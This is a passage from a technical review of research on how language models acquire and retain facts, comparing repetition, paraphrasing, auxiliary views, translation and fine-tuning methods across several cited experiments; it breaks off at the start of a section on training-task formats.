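Rewording the descriptions of some facts can help a model answer questions about other facts that are described only once. Allen-Zhu and Li added another 100,000 people to the training data, each with five reworded and shuffled biographies. They called these people celebrities because real celebrities also have many web pages about them. The original 100,000 people still had one shuffled biography each, and the researchers fine-tuned the model only on questions about the celebrities. Accuracy on questions about the original people still rose from 4.4% to 86.8%.

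The effect also appeared with more natural text. When a Llama model wrote the biographies, adding celebrities raised accuracy on the others from 10.0% to 76.3%. Accuracy reached 82.2% when all the biographies repeated the full name throughout.

In both kinds of data, the original people's attributes had become more closely tied to their names, as measured by the classifiers. The model seems to have learned a general way of storing biographical details from the celebrities and then used it for everyone. This only worked when the celebrities' texts were like everyone else's. Adding Wikipedia articles and books instead of the celebrity biographies improved the model's English but not its recall. The benefit was also smaller when the celebrities' sentences came in varying orders while everyone else's came in a fixed order.

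In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) describe in more detail how this could happen. They trained a model on similar biographies and tested it on sentence templates it had not seen for the person in question. The model first learned only which values were common. Its accuracy on individual people then stayed near zero for a period that grew almost in proportion to the number of people, before rising.

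During the flat period, the model was learning to pay attention to the person's name when predicting an attribute. The flat period disappeared when Zucchet and colleagues trained a new model with attention patterns copied from one that had passed this stage. It was also much shorter when some people appeared more often than others, probably because attention patterns learned from frequent examples also work for rare ones. But if a very small group dominated the data, the model tended to overfit to that group. These results are only partly comparable to those with celebrities, because Zucchet and colleagues varied how often people appeared, while Allen-Zhu and Li gave some people more varied biographies.

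Web text contains many descriptions of the same well-known people, places and events. A model trained on it may therefore recall a fact that appears on only one page better than the 9.7% result suggests, if that page resembles the text about better-known subjects.

### Varying the number of contexts per fact

The biography experiment compares one description with five, but it doesn't show how much variety is enough. Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis studied this in *Facts in Stats* (2025), using much simpler data that let them change the amount of variety in small steps.

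Each of the 100 facts is a pair of tokens, and the model has to learn that the first goes with the second. The rest of each 50-token sequence consists of three kinds of filler token. A template sets the probabilities with which these follow one another and the two positions where the fact's tokens go. There are ten templates, and each fact appears in one to nine of them during training. The test places each fact in templates where the model has never seen it. The model receives the first half of a sequence, including the fact's first token, and has to write the second half.

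Every fact and every template appears about equally often at each level of variety, and only the combinations of facts and templates change. This isolates the effect of variety better than adding rewordings to a corpus, which would also make the fact more frequent.

Behnia and colleagues measured whether the model produced the right token, whether it put a fact token in the right place, and whether its filler followed the template's probabilities. They found that one or two templates per fact could damage any of these, depending on how the templates differed:

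| What differs between templates | Recalling the fact | Placing it correctly | Writing the filler |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Positions only | Severe failure | Much slower, or fails | Little effect |
| Filler probabilities only | Slight delay | Little effect | Gets worse with long training |
| Both | Failure | Much slower, or fails | Gets worse with long training |

Putting the answer in a fixed position made up for most of the recall lost through lack of variety. This gives the model less to work out, but real sentences rarely have such a reliable cue. The filler results also show that repetition can harm more than recall, since the model got worse at continuing an otherwise familiar kind of text when it contained an unfamiliar fact.

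The best level of variety depended on how long training lasted. After about 3,000 steps, intermediate variety gave the best recall in new templates. Models trained with high variety caught up later, and by 16,000 steps they had overtaken those trained with low variety. With very low variety, further training hardly helped unless the fact's positions were fixed.

The low-variety models recalled facts almost perfectly in templates where they had seen them, while the high-variety models initially made errors in familiar and new templates alike. This suggests that the high-variety models just needed more training. Stopping an experiment too early could therefore make varied text wrongly appear worse.

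### Swapping in parts of a better model

Behnia and colleagues next asked which part of the model caused the failure. They trained new models with one template per fact, but replaced some components with frozen copies from a model trained with nine templates per fact. These components included the embeddings, which turn each input token into a list of numbers, and the unembeddings, which turn the model's final activations into scores for possible next tokens.

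After 10,000 steps, the results in new templates were as follows, for templates that differed in both positions and filler:

| Components copied from the high-variety model | Correct facts |
| --- | --- |
| None | 47.6% |
| Embeddings | 5.4% |
| Unembeddings | 60.0% |
| Embeddings and unembeddings | 88.8% |
| Embeddings, unembeddings and attention patterns | 96.3% |

Copying only the embeddings raised placement accuracy from 54.5% to 99.4%, so the model put a fact token in the right place but usually chose the wrong token. Copying only the unembeddings sped up learning but did not fix recall by the end of training, so the model needed both good embeddings and good unembeddings.

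The same architecture could therefore reach a general solution on the low-variety data, given a better starting point. But the copied components came from a model trained on the same 100 facts, so they may have carried over some knowledge of those facts. The swaps help to locate the failure, but a developer who has no varied text can't use them to fix it.

Another test by Behnia and colleagues resembles the failed fine-tuning in the biography experiment. They took a trained low-variety model, froze everything except the unembeddings, and retrained those on varied data. Recall improved only marginally. They also retrained the unembeddings of a high-variety model on low-variety data, with the rest of the model frozen, and it lost no recall in new templates. When they let the whole model change, the same low-variety data damaged it.

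### Small models, template text and simple facts

Size alone probably doesn't explain the failures. Behnia and colleagues' main models had four layers, but recall also failed with very low variety in models with one and ten layers. Zhang and colleagues found the gap between mixed and two-stage training in models over 20 times as large as Allen-Zhu and Li's basic model. But all these models are far smaller than current commercial assistants, and a larger model may need fewer descriptions of each fact.

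The facts are unusually simple. Most attributes are short, come from a list of at most a few hundred values, and are unrelated to the person's other attributes. In a real biography, a person's university, profession and employer often fit together. This could make a fact easier to infer, but it could also give the model more ways to predict the fact without using the name. The biographies written by Llama have more natural sentences but contain the same random attributes.

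Allen-Zhu and Li also tested only one kind of rewording. They used one question per attribute, and the model had practised answering that question about other people during fine-tuning. The 96.6% result therefore applies only when a fact learned from statements is tested with a familiar type of question. Other formats could give very different results, as they did in Jang and colleagues' experiment with capital cities.

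The largest difference from ordinary pretraining may be how often the facts appear. The biographies were the model's entire training text, whereas any one fact makes up a tiny part of a web corpus. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) reports tests that mixed invented biographies into web text and trained models of 14 million to 6.9 billion weights. When the biographies' share was small, training for longer barely helped. The number of steps needed to reach a given accuracy grew at least exponentially with the inverse of that share. In some experiments that add facts partway through pretraining, repeating one description also appeared to work better than varying it when batches were large, and fine-tuning on one sentence or many is a separate question.

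Allen-Zhu and Li recommend that developers rewrite rare but important documents before pretraining. A small model can do the rewriting without knowing the facts, and they report that even shuffling sentences or translating them into French can help. Adding five rewrites of a page to a corpus both varies the wording and makes the page's facts appear more often, and either change could make those facts easier to recall.

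## Adding facts partway through pretraining

To separate the effect of varied wording from that of more frequent exposure, researchers can resume pretraining a partly trained model and insert a new fact a fixed number of times, in either one wording or several. Chang and colleagues ran an early controlled experiment of this kind, and their results were much less favourable to rewording than the rise from 9.7% to 96.6% in Allen-Zhu and Li's biography experiment.

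### Ten exposures, 100 steps apart

Chang and colleagues had GPT-4 write 120 Wikipedia-style passages about things that don't exist, such as the fortieth government of Mars. They divided the passages into three groups of 40 and trained the model on one group once, on another ten times in identical form, and on the third ten times in different wordings.

The repeated exposures were 100 training steps apart. Each step updates the model's weights once, using a batch of text. The researchers kept OLMo's original pretraining batch size of 2,048 sequences of 2,048 tokens each, or about 4.2 million tokens. After the last exposure, they continued training on ordinary text for about 1,500 steps to see how quickly the model forgot the facts.

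The log-probability of the correct phrase jumped after every exposure. It took several steps to peak, because the training algorithm carries part of each update over into the next ones. It then fell until the next exposure, but the model kept some of each gain, so the gains built up over the ten exposures.

To measure forgetting, the researchers compared the log-probability after the last exposure with its starting value:

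Share retained after t steps = [log P(t steps after the last peak) − log P(before any exposure)] / [log P(at the last peak) − log P(before any exposure)]

If the log-probability of a phrase was −12 before any exposure, −6 at the last peak and −9 some time later, the model has retained half of the gain. The share retained fell roughly in a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of steps:

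Drop in share retained between steps t₁ and t₂ ≈ a × log₁₀(t₂/t₁)

With a forgetting rate a of 0.25, the model loses a quarter of its peak gain between steps 10 and 100 and another quarter between steps 100 and 1,000.

Exact duplicates produced larger immediate gains than paraphrases, even on paraphrased test sentences. But the model usually forgot duplicated passages faster, and by step 2,000 the two kinds of training gave similar results. Training on paraphrases also nearly closed the gap in performance between test sentences taken word for word from the passage and reworded ones.

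The models did not always forget paraphrased passages more slowly than duplicated ones. On reworded test sentences, the model with 7 billion weights no longer did so at its latest checkpoint, which had trained on 1.5 trillion tokens. On the same test, a model with 1 billion weights forgot paraphrased passages faster than duplicated ones at its middle checkpoint.

The paraphrases may also have been at a disadvantage because GPT-4 was asked to reword concisely. The example that Chang and colleagues print is much shorter than the original. One test sentence about the Martian government should end in "Zorgon's leadership", a phrase missing from the paraphrase. Another should end in "Mars' inhabitants", but the paraphrase leaves out the whole statement. A model can hardly learn to predict a phrase from a text that omits it, so the experiment probably understates what complete paraphrases could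 do.

### How long an inserted fact lasts

Chang and colleagues extended the forgetting lines to zero to estimate how long a fact could go unmentioned before the model lost the whole gain. The estimate was about 95 billion tokens for duplicated passages and reworded test sentences at the middle checkpoint. They suggest that a model can't learn a fact whose mentions are further apart than this, however long pretraining lasts, because it loses each gain before the next mention. The figure is uncertain because it lies far beyond the period they observed.

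Later experiments found the same pattern of learning and forgetting. *Learned, Then Lost* (2026) reports that changing one row in a batch of 256 had a measurable effect about 50 steps later. By the end of training the effect was no longer detectable, although the test could have detected it at its earlier size. For *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1 billion weights on 100 billion tokens and inserted texts only during certain parts of training. The final model had not memorised texts that appeared only in the first quarter, but it had memorised those from the last quarter especially well.

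A developer can counter forgetting by repeating a fact when its probability drops. Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, did this with invented facts while training a model with 1.5 billion weights. Every 1,000 steps, their program measured the probability the model assigned to the facts and adjusted how often they appeared in the upcoming training text. The probability rose steadily, stayed close to its target, and ended at 0.05, against a target of 0.08, but the final model answered only 25% of questions about the facts correctly.

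### Repetition and paraphrases at different batch sizes

Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?*, used real documents instead of invented ones. They chose 12 computer science papers, 12 US appellate court opinions and 12 medical case reports, all published after the training data cutoff of OLMo-2, a later version of OLMo. They continued pretraining OLMo-2 models of 1, 7, 13 and 32 billion weights for 100 steps. Every batch combined text about the documents with ordinary web text.

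The researchers built 6,435 factual test sentences from single statements in the documents and 430 inference sentences that combine several statements. They also made multiple-choice versions of many of them. A factual sentence stays close to the original wording but includes enough context to stand alone, such as the name of the paper that a claim comes from.

Lee and colleagues compared repetition with paraphrasing on only six documents. They trained models either on the originals alone or on a rotation of the originals and nine paraphrases. In the 7-billion-weight model with a batch size of 64, repeating the originals improved inference for about 20 exposures. Performance then levelled off before dropping sharply as the model overfitted. With the nine paraphrases, inference kept improving until about 40 exposures.

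The benefit appeared only in models with at least 7 billion weights, and paraphrasing slightly harmed the 1-billion-weight model. Repetition became more stable as batches grew, and at a batch size of 256 it was almost as good for inference as paraphrasing. For factual recall, paraphrases helped the larger models when batches were small, but at a batch size of 256 the original wording worked better in the models with 7 and 13 billion weights.

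### Can batch size explain the conflicting results?

Lee and colleagues argue that batch size reconciles Allen-Zhu and Li's results with those of Chang and colleagues. Their explanation works as follows:

1. Each update averages the errors on all the text in a batch. If the batch is small, an inserted document makes up a large share of it and has a strong effect on the weights.
2. Many strong updates towards exactly the same text make the model overfit to its wording. Paraphrases slow this down because the text differs from one exposure to the next.
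3. A large batch contains more ordinary text, which also limits overfitting. Paraphrases then have less damage to prevent.
4. The ordinary text also weakens what the model learns from each exposure. Repeating one wording may then teach exact facts better than spreading the exposures over ten wordings.

Allen-Zhu and Li used batches of 96 sequences with 512 tokens each, or about 49,000 tokens in total. Chang and colleagues used batches about 85 times as large. This difference fits the explanation, but the studies also differed in other ways.

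Allen-Zhu and Li trained only on biographies. A larger batch would have added other people's biographies, not ordinary web text, so it's unclear whether it would have limited overfitting in the same way. Their training also covered each person hundreds of times, while Chang and colleagues used each passage at most ten times. In tests by Lee and colleagues, exact repetition still helped well beyond ten exposures, even with small batches. The number of exposures could therefore explain much of the conflict, even if batch size had no effect.

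Chang and colleagues had themselves repeated their experiment with a batch size of 128, close to Allen-Zhu and Li's 96. These are the forgetting rates for the 7-billion-weight model at the middle checkpoint, where a higher number means faster forgetting:

| Test sentence | Duplicates, batch of 2,048 | Paraphrases, batch of 2,048 | Duplicates, batch of 128 | Paraphrases, batch of 128 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
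| Word for word | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Reworded | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Combining statements | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.26 |

Smaller batches made the model forget everything faster, and the advantage of paraphrases disappeared. If small batches generally favoured paraphrasing, one would expect the advantage to grow. This is only a partial test, because the passages still appeared just ten times and the researchers restarted the training algorithm without its stored state. It also measures only forgetting, not how much the model initially learned.

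Wei and colleagues inserted biographies into the pretraining text of models with 1 and 8 billion weights, using a large batch size of 1,024. They trained some models on up to 256 exact copies of a biography and others on paraphrases. When the prompt gave only a person's name, the larger model recalled more personal details after training on many paraphrases than on the same number of exact copies. So paraphrases can help with large batches too, at least when the fact appears often and the prompt leaves out the rest of the biography.

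They also inserted reworded versions of multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a general knowledge benchmark, but the model still failed to answer the original questions.

Batch size probably affects how much paraphrasing helps, since Lee and colleagues varied it and saw the benefit shrink. But they did not rerun either earlier experiment at the other's batch size, so they have not shown that batch size caused the disagreement between the two.

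### Why other genres can work better than paraphrases

A paraphrase changes the words of a document but keeps its perspective, while an auxiliary view presents the same knowledge in another genre or framing. Suppose a report describes how Ilse Marrow designed the Tarn Bridge. An auxiliary view might be a textbook chapter that starts with the problem of crossing the water and explains how her design solved it.

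Lee and colleagues had language models turn each document into "auxiliary views": blog posts, textbook chapters, and questions with answers in the style of Stack Exchange. They compared four kinds of training text: the originals, the originals with nine paraphrases, the originals and paraphrases with auxiliary views, and auxiliary views alone. Each kind had the same total number of tokens about the documents, so adding auxiliary views meant repeating the originals and paraphrases less.

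In the main experiments, with a batch size of 256, the advantage of auxiliary views was small or absent in the 1-billion-weight model and grew with model size. The researchers also tested a setting closer to real pretraining. They resumed the 7-billion-weight model from a late checkpoint, with its original data, learning-rate schedule and stored training state, and used a batch size of 1,024. After 100 steps, the results were:

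| Training text | Factual log-probability | Factual multiple choice | Inference log-probability | Inference multiple choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (before the 100 steps) | −16.30 | 34.3% | −14.79 | 41.3% |
| Originals | −10.00 | 37.2% | −12.85 | 42.1% |
| Originals and nine paraphrases | −10.33 | 37.5% | −12.53 | 41.7% |
| Originals, paraphrases and auxiliary views | −9.56 | 40.3% | −10.82 | 49.2% |
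| Auxiliary views only | −11.99 | 42.3% | −10.62 | 50.9% |

Paraphrases made little difference here. They lowered inference accuracy by 0.4 points, or about one of the 322 questions. Adding auxiliary views to the paraphrases raised factual accuracy by almost 3 points and inference accuracy by 7.5 points.

Training only on auxiliary views gave the best multiple-choice results but the worst factual log-probability of any trained model. Log-probability depends on the exact wording, which the auxiliary views often change, while multiple choice only requires the model to recognise the right answer. A developer who wants a model to reproduce a legal definition exactly should therefore keep the original text in the training data, but this may not be necessary if the goal is to answer questions.

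Lee and colleagues checked whether the auxiliary views simply contained more of the test answers, which would make the result less interesting. For facts, they contained fewer. The exact answer phrase appeared in the originals for 70% of factual test sentences, in at least one of 49 paraphrases for 60%, and in the auxiliary views for only 33%. For inference sentences, coverage was about the same in the originals and the auxiliary views.

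The benefit also did not seem to come from a stronger model passing on its own knowledge. The researchers generated the auxiliary views again with 11 model configurations. The trained model's best factual accuracy ranged from 38.5% to 40.5%, compared with 37.7% for paraphrases, and was unrelated to the generating model's knowledge of the subject. gpt-oss-20B, which had the least knowledge of the documents' fields, produced the most effective views. The amount of text a model generated did matter. Because the total number of training tokens was fixed, more text meant less repetition.

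The result isn't explained by question-and-answer text having an unfair advantage on a test made of questions, either. Textbook chapters alone gave 39.4% on factual multiple choice, the Stack Exchange texts 39.8% and blog posts 38.8%.

Lee and colleagues believe that seeing knowledge in several conceptual frames helps a model form a more general representation of it, which then also helps with individual facts. A simpler explanation for part of the benefit may be that the auxiliary views changed the order of the facts. The paraphrases kept that order, since they followed each document paragraph by paragraph and retained its headings and technical terms. As in Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies, the new order may have mattered more than the new wording. Testing paraphrases that shuffle the facts would help to separate the two explanations.

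Adding auxiliary views also improved all four measures in four of five other models with 7 to 12 billion weights. In the fifth, OLMo-3 7B, factual log-probability fell slightly. Human-written views also helped larger models more, but the researchers could test this on only two documents.

They also tried adding background material, such as textbook chapters on concepts that a paper assumes its readers know. With the same number of tokens, this material did not consistently beat paraphrases, so new text on related subjects was not enough to reproduce the benefit of auxiliary views.

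By the researchers' token counts, text about the 36 documents made up about two-fifths of each batch in the main experiments, a much higher share than in normal pretraining. Even the test at a batch size of 1,024 lasted only 100 steps, and it did not measure how much the model retained afterwards. Experiments by Chang and colleagues show that an early advantage can disappear within 2,000 steps, so it's uncertain how long the gains from auxiliary views last.

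### What changes in the weights

Lee and colleagues also compared the weights of the feed-forward layers before and after training. These layers process each token's internal representation separately, and many researchers think they store much of a model's factual knowledge. For each layer, Lee and colleagues measured how much the weights had changed and whether the change was spread out or concentrated in a few places.

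In the 7-billion-weight model, training on the originals and paraphrases moved the weights most. Adding auxiliary views reduced the movement, but the weights still moved more than after training on the originals alone. The researchers call this compression. They think a model has to change many weights to absorb superficial differences in wording, but can fit different explanations of the same idea into a shared representation.

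Training with auxiliary views changed the middle and final layers more than training on the originals did, and changed roughly layers 16 to 24 less. The 1-billion-weight model, which gained little from auxiliary views, showed no such pattern.

This suggests a more general representation, but the evidence is weak. Training on the originals changed the weights least but gave worse results than training on auxiliary views, so a smaller change doesn't by itself indicate better learning. The weights also kept changing after test performance had stopped improving, by about step 50. To show that the pattern causes better recall, researchers would have to intervene on it, for example by freezing particular layers during training.

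### Facts inserted in another language

Translation is an extreme form of rewording because it changes nearly every word while keeping the fact the same. In *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026) pretrained models from scratch on equal amounts of English and either Arabic or Russian text. During training, they inserted 2,048 invented facts, such as that Arqous is a spice made from celery stalks. Each fact appeared in many short, varied texts, including advertisements, news items and forum replies.

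The researchers divided the facts into 16 groups. Each group had its own combination of about 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 exposures in each language. They then asked four-choice questions and estimated how much an exposure in each language contributed to accuracy. For questions in English, the calculation was:

Accuracy = α + β₁ × (English exposures) + β₂ × (Arabic exposures)

Relative value of an Arabic exposure = 100% × β₂ / β₁

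A value of 100% would mean that reading a fact in Arabic helped with an English question as much as reading it in English. The average over both directions was 0.9% in a model with 360 million weights, so a thousand exposures in the other language helped about as much as nine in the language of the question. The value was 1.9% for English and Russian, and 5.9% for English and Arabic in a 7-billion-weight model.

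A model trained only on English learned the facts easily in that language. Its accuracy on English questions rose from 34% without exposure to the facts to about 96% with many varied exposures, so it could handle new English wordings, but it gained almost nothing from the same fact in Arabic.

This failure occurred even when the grammar was identical. Gaber and colleagues made two copies of English with the same words and sentences but gave each copy its own set of tokens, so "celery" in one copy shared no tokens with "celery" in the other. Facts did not transfer between the copies at all, even in the 7-billion-weight model. When matching tokens shared half of their embeddings, the value of an exposure in the other copy rose to 82.7%.

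This result suggests why ordinary paraphrases transfer so much better. "Ilse Marrow designed the Tarn Bridge" and "The designer of the Tarn Bridge was Ilse Marrow" have different structures but share both names. In the Arabic and Russian texts, even the invented names were in another script, so the model had no shared tokens for identifying the subject.

Gaber and colleagues then replaced each Arabic word with an English dictionary equivalent but kept the Arabic word order and grammar. In the small model, this raised the value of an exposure in the other language from 0.9% to 12.6%. The same method raised it from 1.9% to 23.3% for Russian. When they shuffled the dictionary so that words no longer matched in meaning, the value for Arabic was only 3.0%. Writing Arabic in Latin letters without translating it did not help. Shared tokens therefore helped mainly when they had the same meaning.

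The percentages depend on how they are calculated. The original formula assumes that every exposure adds the same amount of accuracy, but accuracy rises quickly over the first exposures and then levels off. Using a curve that levels off lowers the estimate from 12.6% to 0.49% with word-by-word translation, and from 0.9% to 0.15% without it. Translation helps under both methods, but by much less with the curve. The researchers prefer the original, simpler formula because it isolates the effect of the other language more clearly.

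Allen-Zhu and Li report that French translations can help a model learn English facts. This is compatible with these results, since French uses the same alphabet as English and usually keeps names unchanged. When two languages use different scripts, a developer who wants a fact to be available in both should insert it in both. It's a separate question whether removing facts from text in one language, such as Persian, also removes them from a model's answers in another.

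## Fine-tuning on a repeated sentence or on varied examples

Lee and colleagues found that paraphrases helped most with small batches. Fine-tuning on a single new fact is an extreme case of small-batch training. O'Neill and colleagues trained on one example at a time, with no ordinary text mixed in, and found that varied examples worked much better than a repeated sentence.

### Two formats or 24 examples

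The researchers used Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion weights and 247 invented facts, most of which contradict common knowledge. In repeated-statement training, the model saw the same sentence in two fixed formats. In varied-example training, it saw 24 different examples. Each example reworded the fact, asked and answered a question about it, gave a consequence in a short scenario, or contrasted the fact with the rule it breaks.

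The test questions came in five types, shown here for Zorvathine, the invented metal that melts when it gets cold:

| Type | What the question asks | Strictly correct answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recall | The metal's phase behaviour | It melts below −10 °C |
| Paraphrase | What happens to it below −10 °C | It melts |
| Application | How to turn the solid metal into a liquid | Cool it below −10 °C |
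| Composition | Whether a vessel made of it could hold liquid nitrogen and stay solid | No, the cold would melt it |
| Counterfactual | How it responds to cooling, compared with an ordinary metal | It melts |

Strict grading required the conclusion that the question asked for. Lenient grading also accepted answers that only stated the fact, so the gap between the two scores is how often a model repeated the fact without using it. The gap was 26 to 28 percentage points after training on a repeated statement and 3 to 4 points after training on varied examples. The result was similar for both model sizes, and for both LoRA and full fine-tuning of the smaller model.

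Strict accuracy on the application, composition and counterfactual questions was higher after varied training, so the smaller gap didn't come from the model no longer stating the fact at all.

To test whether the model needed more training on the repeated sentence, O'Neill and colleagues increased the number of training steps from 24 to 192. The model still did well on recall and paraphrase questions, but it showed no consistent improvement on the three harder types. This control used only one training run.

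The varied examples might also have had an unfair advantage, because some of them stated consequences like those in the test. So the researchers trained a model on 24 prompts that only asked it to recall or restate the fact. It still learned to use the facts. After 192 steps, the gap was 5.4 points, compared with 27.4 points for the repeated sentence.

In Lee and colleagues' experiments with large batches, paraphrases alone barely improved inference. Batch size may explain some of the difference from O'Neill and colleagues' results, but the texts also differed. O'Neill and colleagues used single-sentence facts, while Lee and colleagues' inference questions combined several statements from a long document.

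### Earlier facts under later training

A developer who updates a model regularly also needs the model to retain earlier updates. O'Neill and colleagues fine-tuned the smaller model on twenty facts, one after another, then tested it again on the first nineteen, leaving out the counterfactual questions. After training on a repeated sentence for each fact, the model answered 1% of the questions correctly under strict grading. After training on varied examples, it answered 46% correctly. On a second set of invented facts, the scores were 2.9% and 36.8%.

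The researchers also tried distillation, in which one copy of the model (the teacher) has the fact in its prompt and another copy (the student) learns to match the teacher's next-token probabilities without being shown the fact. The students, all trained on the varied prompts, retained 13% when they learned from answers the teacher had generated in advance, and 27% or 31% when they learned from answers they generated themselves during training. Ordinary fine-tuning on the varied examples retained more, at 46%.

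To find out whether retention depends on how a fact is taught or on what comes after it, O'Neill and colleagues wrote one fact into the model, followed by ten others, and varied the two kinds of training independently. They repeated this for 24 original facts. These are the shares of questions about the original fact that the model still answered correctly:

| Training on the original fact | Ten later facts as repeated statements | Ten later facts as varied examples |
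| --- | --- | --- |
| Repeated statement | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

Whether the later facts were taught by repetition or with varied examples made a difference of about 38 points, but the same choice for the original fact had no clear effect. A developer could therefore teach a model about the Tarn Bridge with 24 varied examples, and the model could still lose that fact when a colleague teaches it ten other facts by repetition.

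It is less obvious why a fact taught by repetition does so well when varied examples follow it. The later examples may give the model practice in answering questions from its weights, which would also help with the earlier fact. Jang and colleagues' second model similarly benefited from practice on other facts, and Allen-Zhu and Li's models benefited from varied biographies of other people.

### Forgotten facts that leave a trace

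A model that can no longer answer questions about a fact may still have some record of it. O'Neill and colleagues tracked the log-probability of one standard sentence for each fact, on a scale where 0 was its value before training and 1 its value just after. After the model had been taught twenty facts by repetition, it failed every question about an earlier fact in 54 cases. In those cases, the sentence's log-probability had kept a median of 69% of its gain from training.

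The wrong answers also suggest that newer facts interfered with recall of older ones. Of 327 wrong answers about these forgotten facts, 225 contained material from a fact the researchers added later. For instance, a model asked about Zorvathine might describe another invented substance.

This is only indirect evidence that the fact is still usable, because a model can assign a high probability to a familiar sentence without being able to answer questions about it, as the experiments on repetition show. O'Neill and colleagues did not try to recover the forgotten answers.

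*When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) reports a more direct test. When researchers fine-tuned a pretrained model on new facts, its recall of old facts collapsed while it could still recall almost none of the new ones. They then removed the top singular direction from each weight update, which is the direction in which the update is strongest. This restored recall of the old facts, but removing a random direction of the same size did not. So at least part of the loss came from a shift common to all the new facts, which blocked the old facts without erasing them.

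When the new facts were about invented individuals, recall of the old facts also recovered by itself as training continued, and later declined more slowly. Recall did not recover when the new facts shared a pattern that helped predict their answers. Training on one repeated sentence may be an extreme case of this, because the model can reduce its error by making one answer more likely everywhere. That would fit the wrong answers O'Neill and colleagues found, but nobody has tested the explanation on their models.

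To reduce possible interference between updates, O'Neill and colleagues added a penalty that pushed each new LoRA adapter to respond to different directions in the model's internal states than earlier adapters did. The penalty cut the overlap by more than half, but accuracy on application and composition questions about earlier facts was 46.7% with the penalty and 44.4% without it, too small a difference to establish a benefit.

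### Update size and general ability

The difference between 1% and 46% can't be attributed to variety alone. Twenty-four steps on one sentence changed the weights more than twenty-four steps on varied examples did, and larger changes usually cause more forgetting. O'Neill and colleagues did not control for this. A fairer test would match the size of the weight changes, for example by stopping training on the repeated sentence earlier.

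Even fine-tuning on varied examples damaged the model's other abilities. After twenty facts, its score on 100 unrelated questions about mathematics, general knowledge and following formats fell from 81.0% to 62.3%. Its accuracy at using a new fact supplied in the prompt also fell, from 83.3% to 73.9%.

This general damage accounts for only part of the forgetting. When the researchers put the twenty trained facts in the prompt, the model answered 77.4% of the application and composition questions correctly, compared with about 46% for the earlier facts when they were not in the prompt. The model could therefore still reason about facts it was given. But a loss of almost 19 points on unrelated questions, after training on only twenty facts, would be unacceptable in most products.

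Mixing in general training examples may limit the damage. In *Knowledge-Instruct*, Ovadia, Brief and colleagues (2025) trained a Llama model with 8 billion weights on a mix of general instruction data and news articles they had converted into short instructions and answers. Its score on a set of grade-school mathematics problems fell from 77.6% to 75.7%. Models trained first on the articles and then on general instructions scored between 65.5% and 69.6%.

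### How many paraphrases are enough?

An early answer came from Ovadia, Brief and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?*. They fine-tuned three models of 7 billion weights on Wikipedia articles about events after the models' training cutoff, and had GPT-4 write up to ten paraphrases of each passage. Accuracy on 910 multiple-choice questions rose with every increase in the number of paraphrases. The table compares the results with retrieval, in which a search program finds a relevant passage and adds it to the prompt of the original model:

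| Model | Before training | Trained on the original text | Trained with paraphrases | Retrieval instead of training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral 7B | 48.1% | 50.4% | 58.8% | 87.5% |
| Llama 2 7B | 35.3% | 21.9% | 39.2% | 58.5% |
| Orca 2 7B | 45.6% | 51.1% | 56.6% | 87.6% |

Training on the original text alone lowered Llama 2's score below the 25% expected from random guessing. Adding paraphrases more than reversed the drop, but retrieval still scored much higher.

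In their 2025 work, Ovadia and colleagues found that a few paraphrases per fact can be enough. They had GPT-4o write documents about 23 fictional companies. A smaller model then extracted every fact, made sure each one named its company or product, removed duplicates and paraphrased the rest. The researchers used simple templates to turn each paraphrase into the answer to a request such as "Tell me a fact about [company]." Accuracy rose as they increased the number of paraphrases per fact from none to five, but it began to level off at around three.

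Paraphrasing whole documents worked much worse than rewording each fact separately. Accuracy on open-ended questions about the companies was 4.2% after training on the original documents, 17.7% after training on 100 rewordings of each document, and 81.8% with the method that rewords each fact a handful of times. For a model with 14 billion weights, the corresponding figures were 9.4%, 13.3% and 86.2%.

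Several features of the method could be responsible. Each short text names its subject, which also helped with Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies. The facts no longer appear in a fixed sequence, and the request-and-answer format resembles the test. Ovadia and colleagues did not separate these effects, so the plateau at three paraphrases may apply only to facts that someone has already isolated and put into this form.

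In *Comparing Knowledge Injection Methods for LLMs in a Low-Resource Regime*, Abonizio, Almeida and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 2 on 117 recent news articles, adding between 1 and 40 generated variations of each. Accuracy was still rising at 40 variations. They also compared one paraphrasing prompt with a set of four prompts, which asked for a simple version of the article, a clear version, a difficult version, and questions and answers about it. Using all four prompts worked better than plain paraphrasing, and almost as well as retrieving the whole article.

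The researchers conclude that varied prompts are better than a single one. But without the question-and-answer prompt, the other three did about as well as plain paraphrasing, so most of the advantage seems to have come from the training questions. Some of these may have resembled the test questions, since GPT-4o wrote the test questions and also generated training questions. Removing the training questions hurt performance more when GPT-4o had written them than when Llama 2 had.

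The curves from both article experiments combine the effect of variety with that of extra exposure. Abonizio and colleagues trained for two passes over the data regardless of the number of variations, so a model with 40 variations also trained for much longer than a model with one. The same probably applies to the 2023 experiment, which trained for up to five passes. O'Neill and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing results at an equal number of steps.

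The number of paraphrases needed therefore varies. Three may be enough for an isolated fact in a format close to the test, but a long article contains many facts, and a given paraphrase may barely change the wording of some of them. In Abonizio and colleagues' tests, more generated text also tended to lower scores on seven unrelated benchmarks, after a slight rise early in training. Scores showed no clear decline with plain paraphrasing, perhaps because it produced the least text.

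The paraphrases don't need to come from a stronger model, since Llama 2 learned about as much from its own paraphrases as from GPT-4o's. They do need to be complete, unlike the concise paraphrases in Chang and colleagues' experiment. *KItCAT* (2026) uses prompts from Ovadia and colleagues' 2025 work, which instruct the model to keep the text about the same length and not to add or leave out any facts.

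### What the model has to produce

Varied wording may help little if the training task lets the model succeed without recalling the fact. Jan, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Data Doping or True Intelligence?*, took 126 facts about events in 2024 and turned each into four kinds of exercise. The model had to answer a question, fill in a blank, translate the fact from French into English, or convert it into JSON, a structured data format. Separate copies of five models trained on one kind of exercise each, and then all answered the same newly worded questions:

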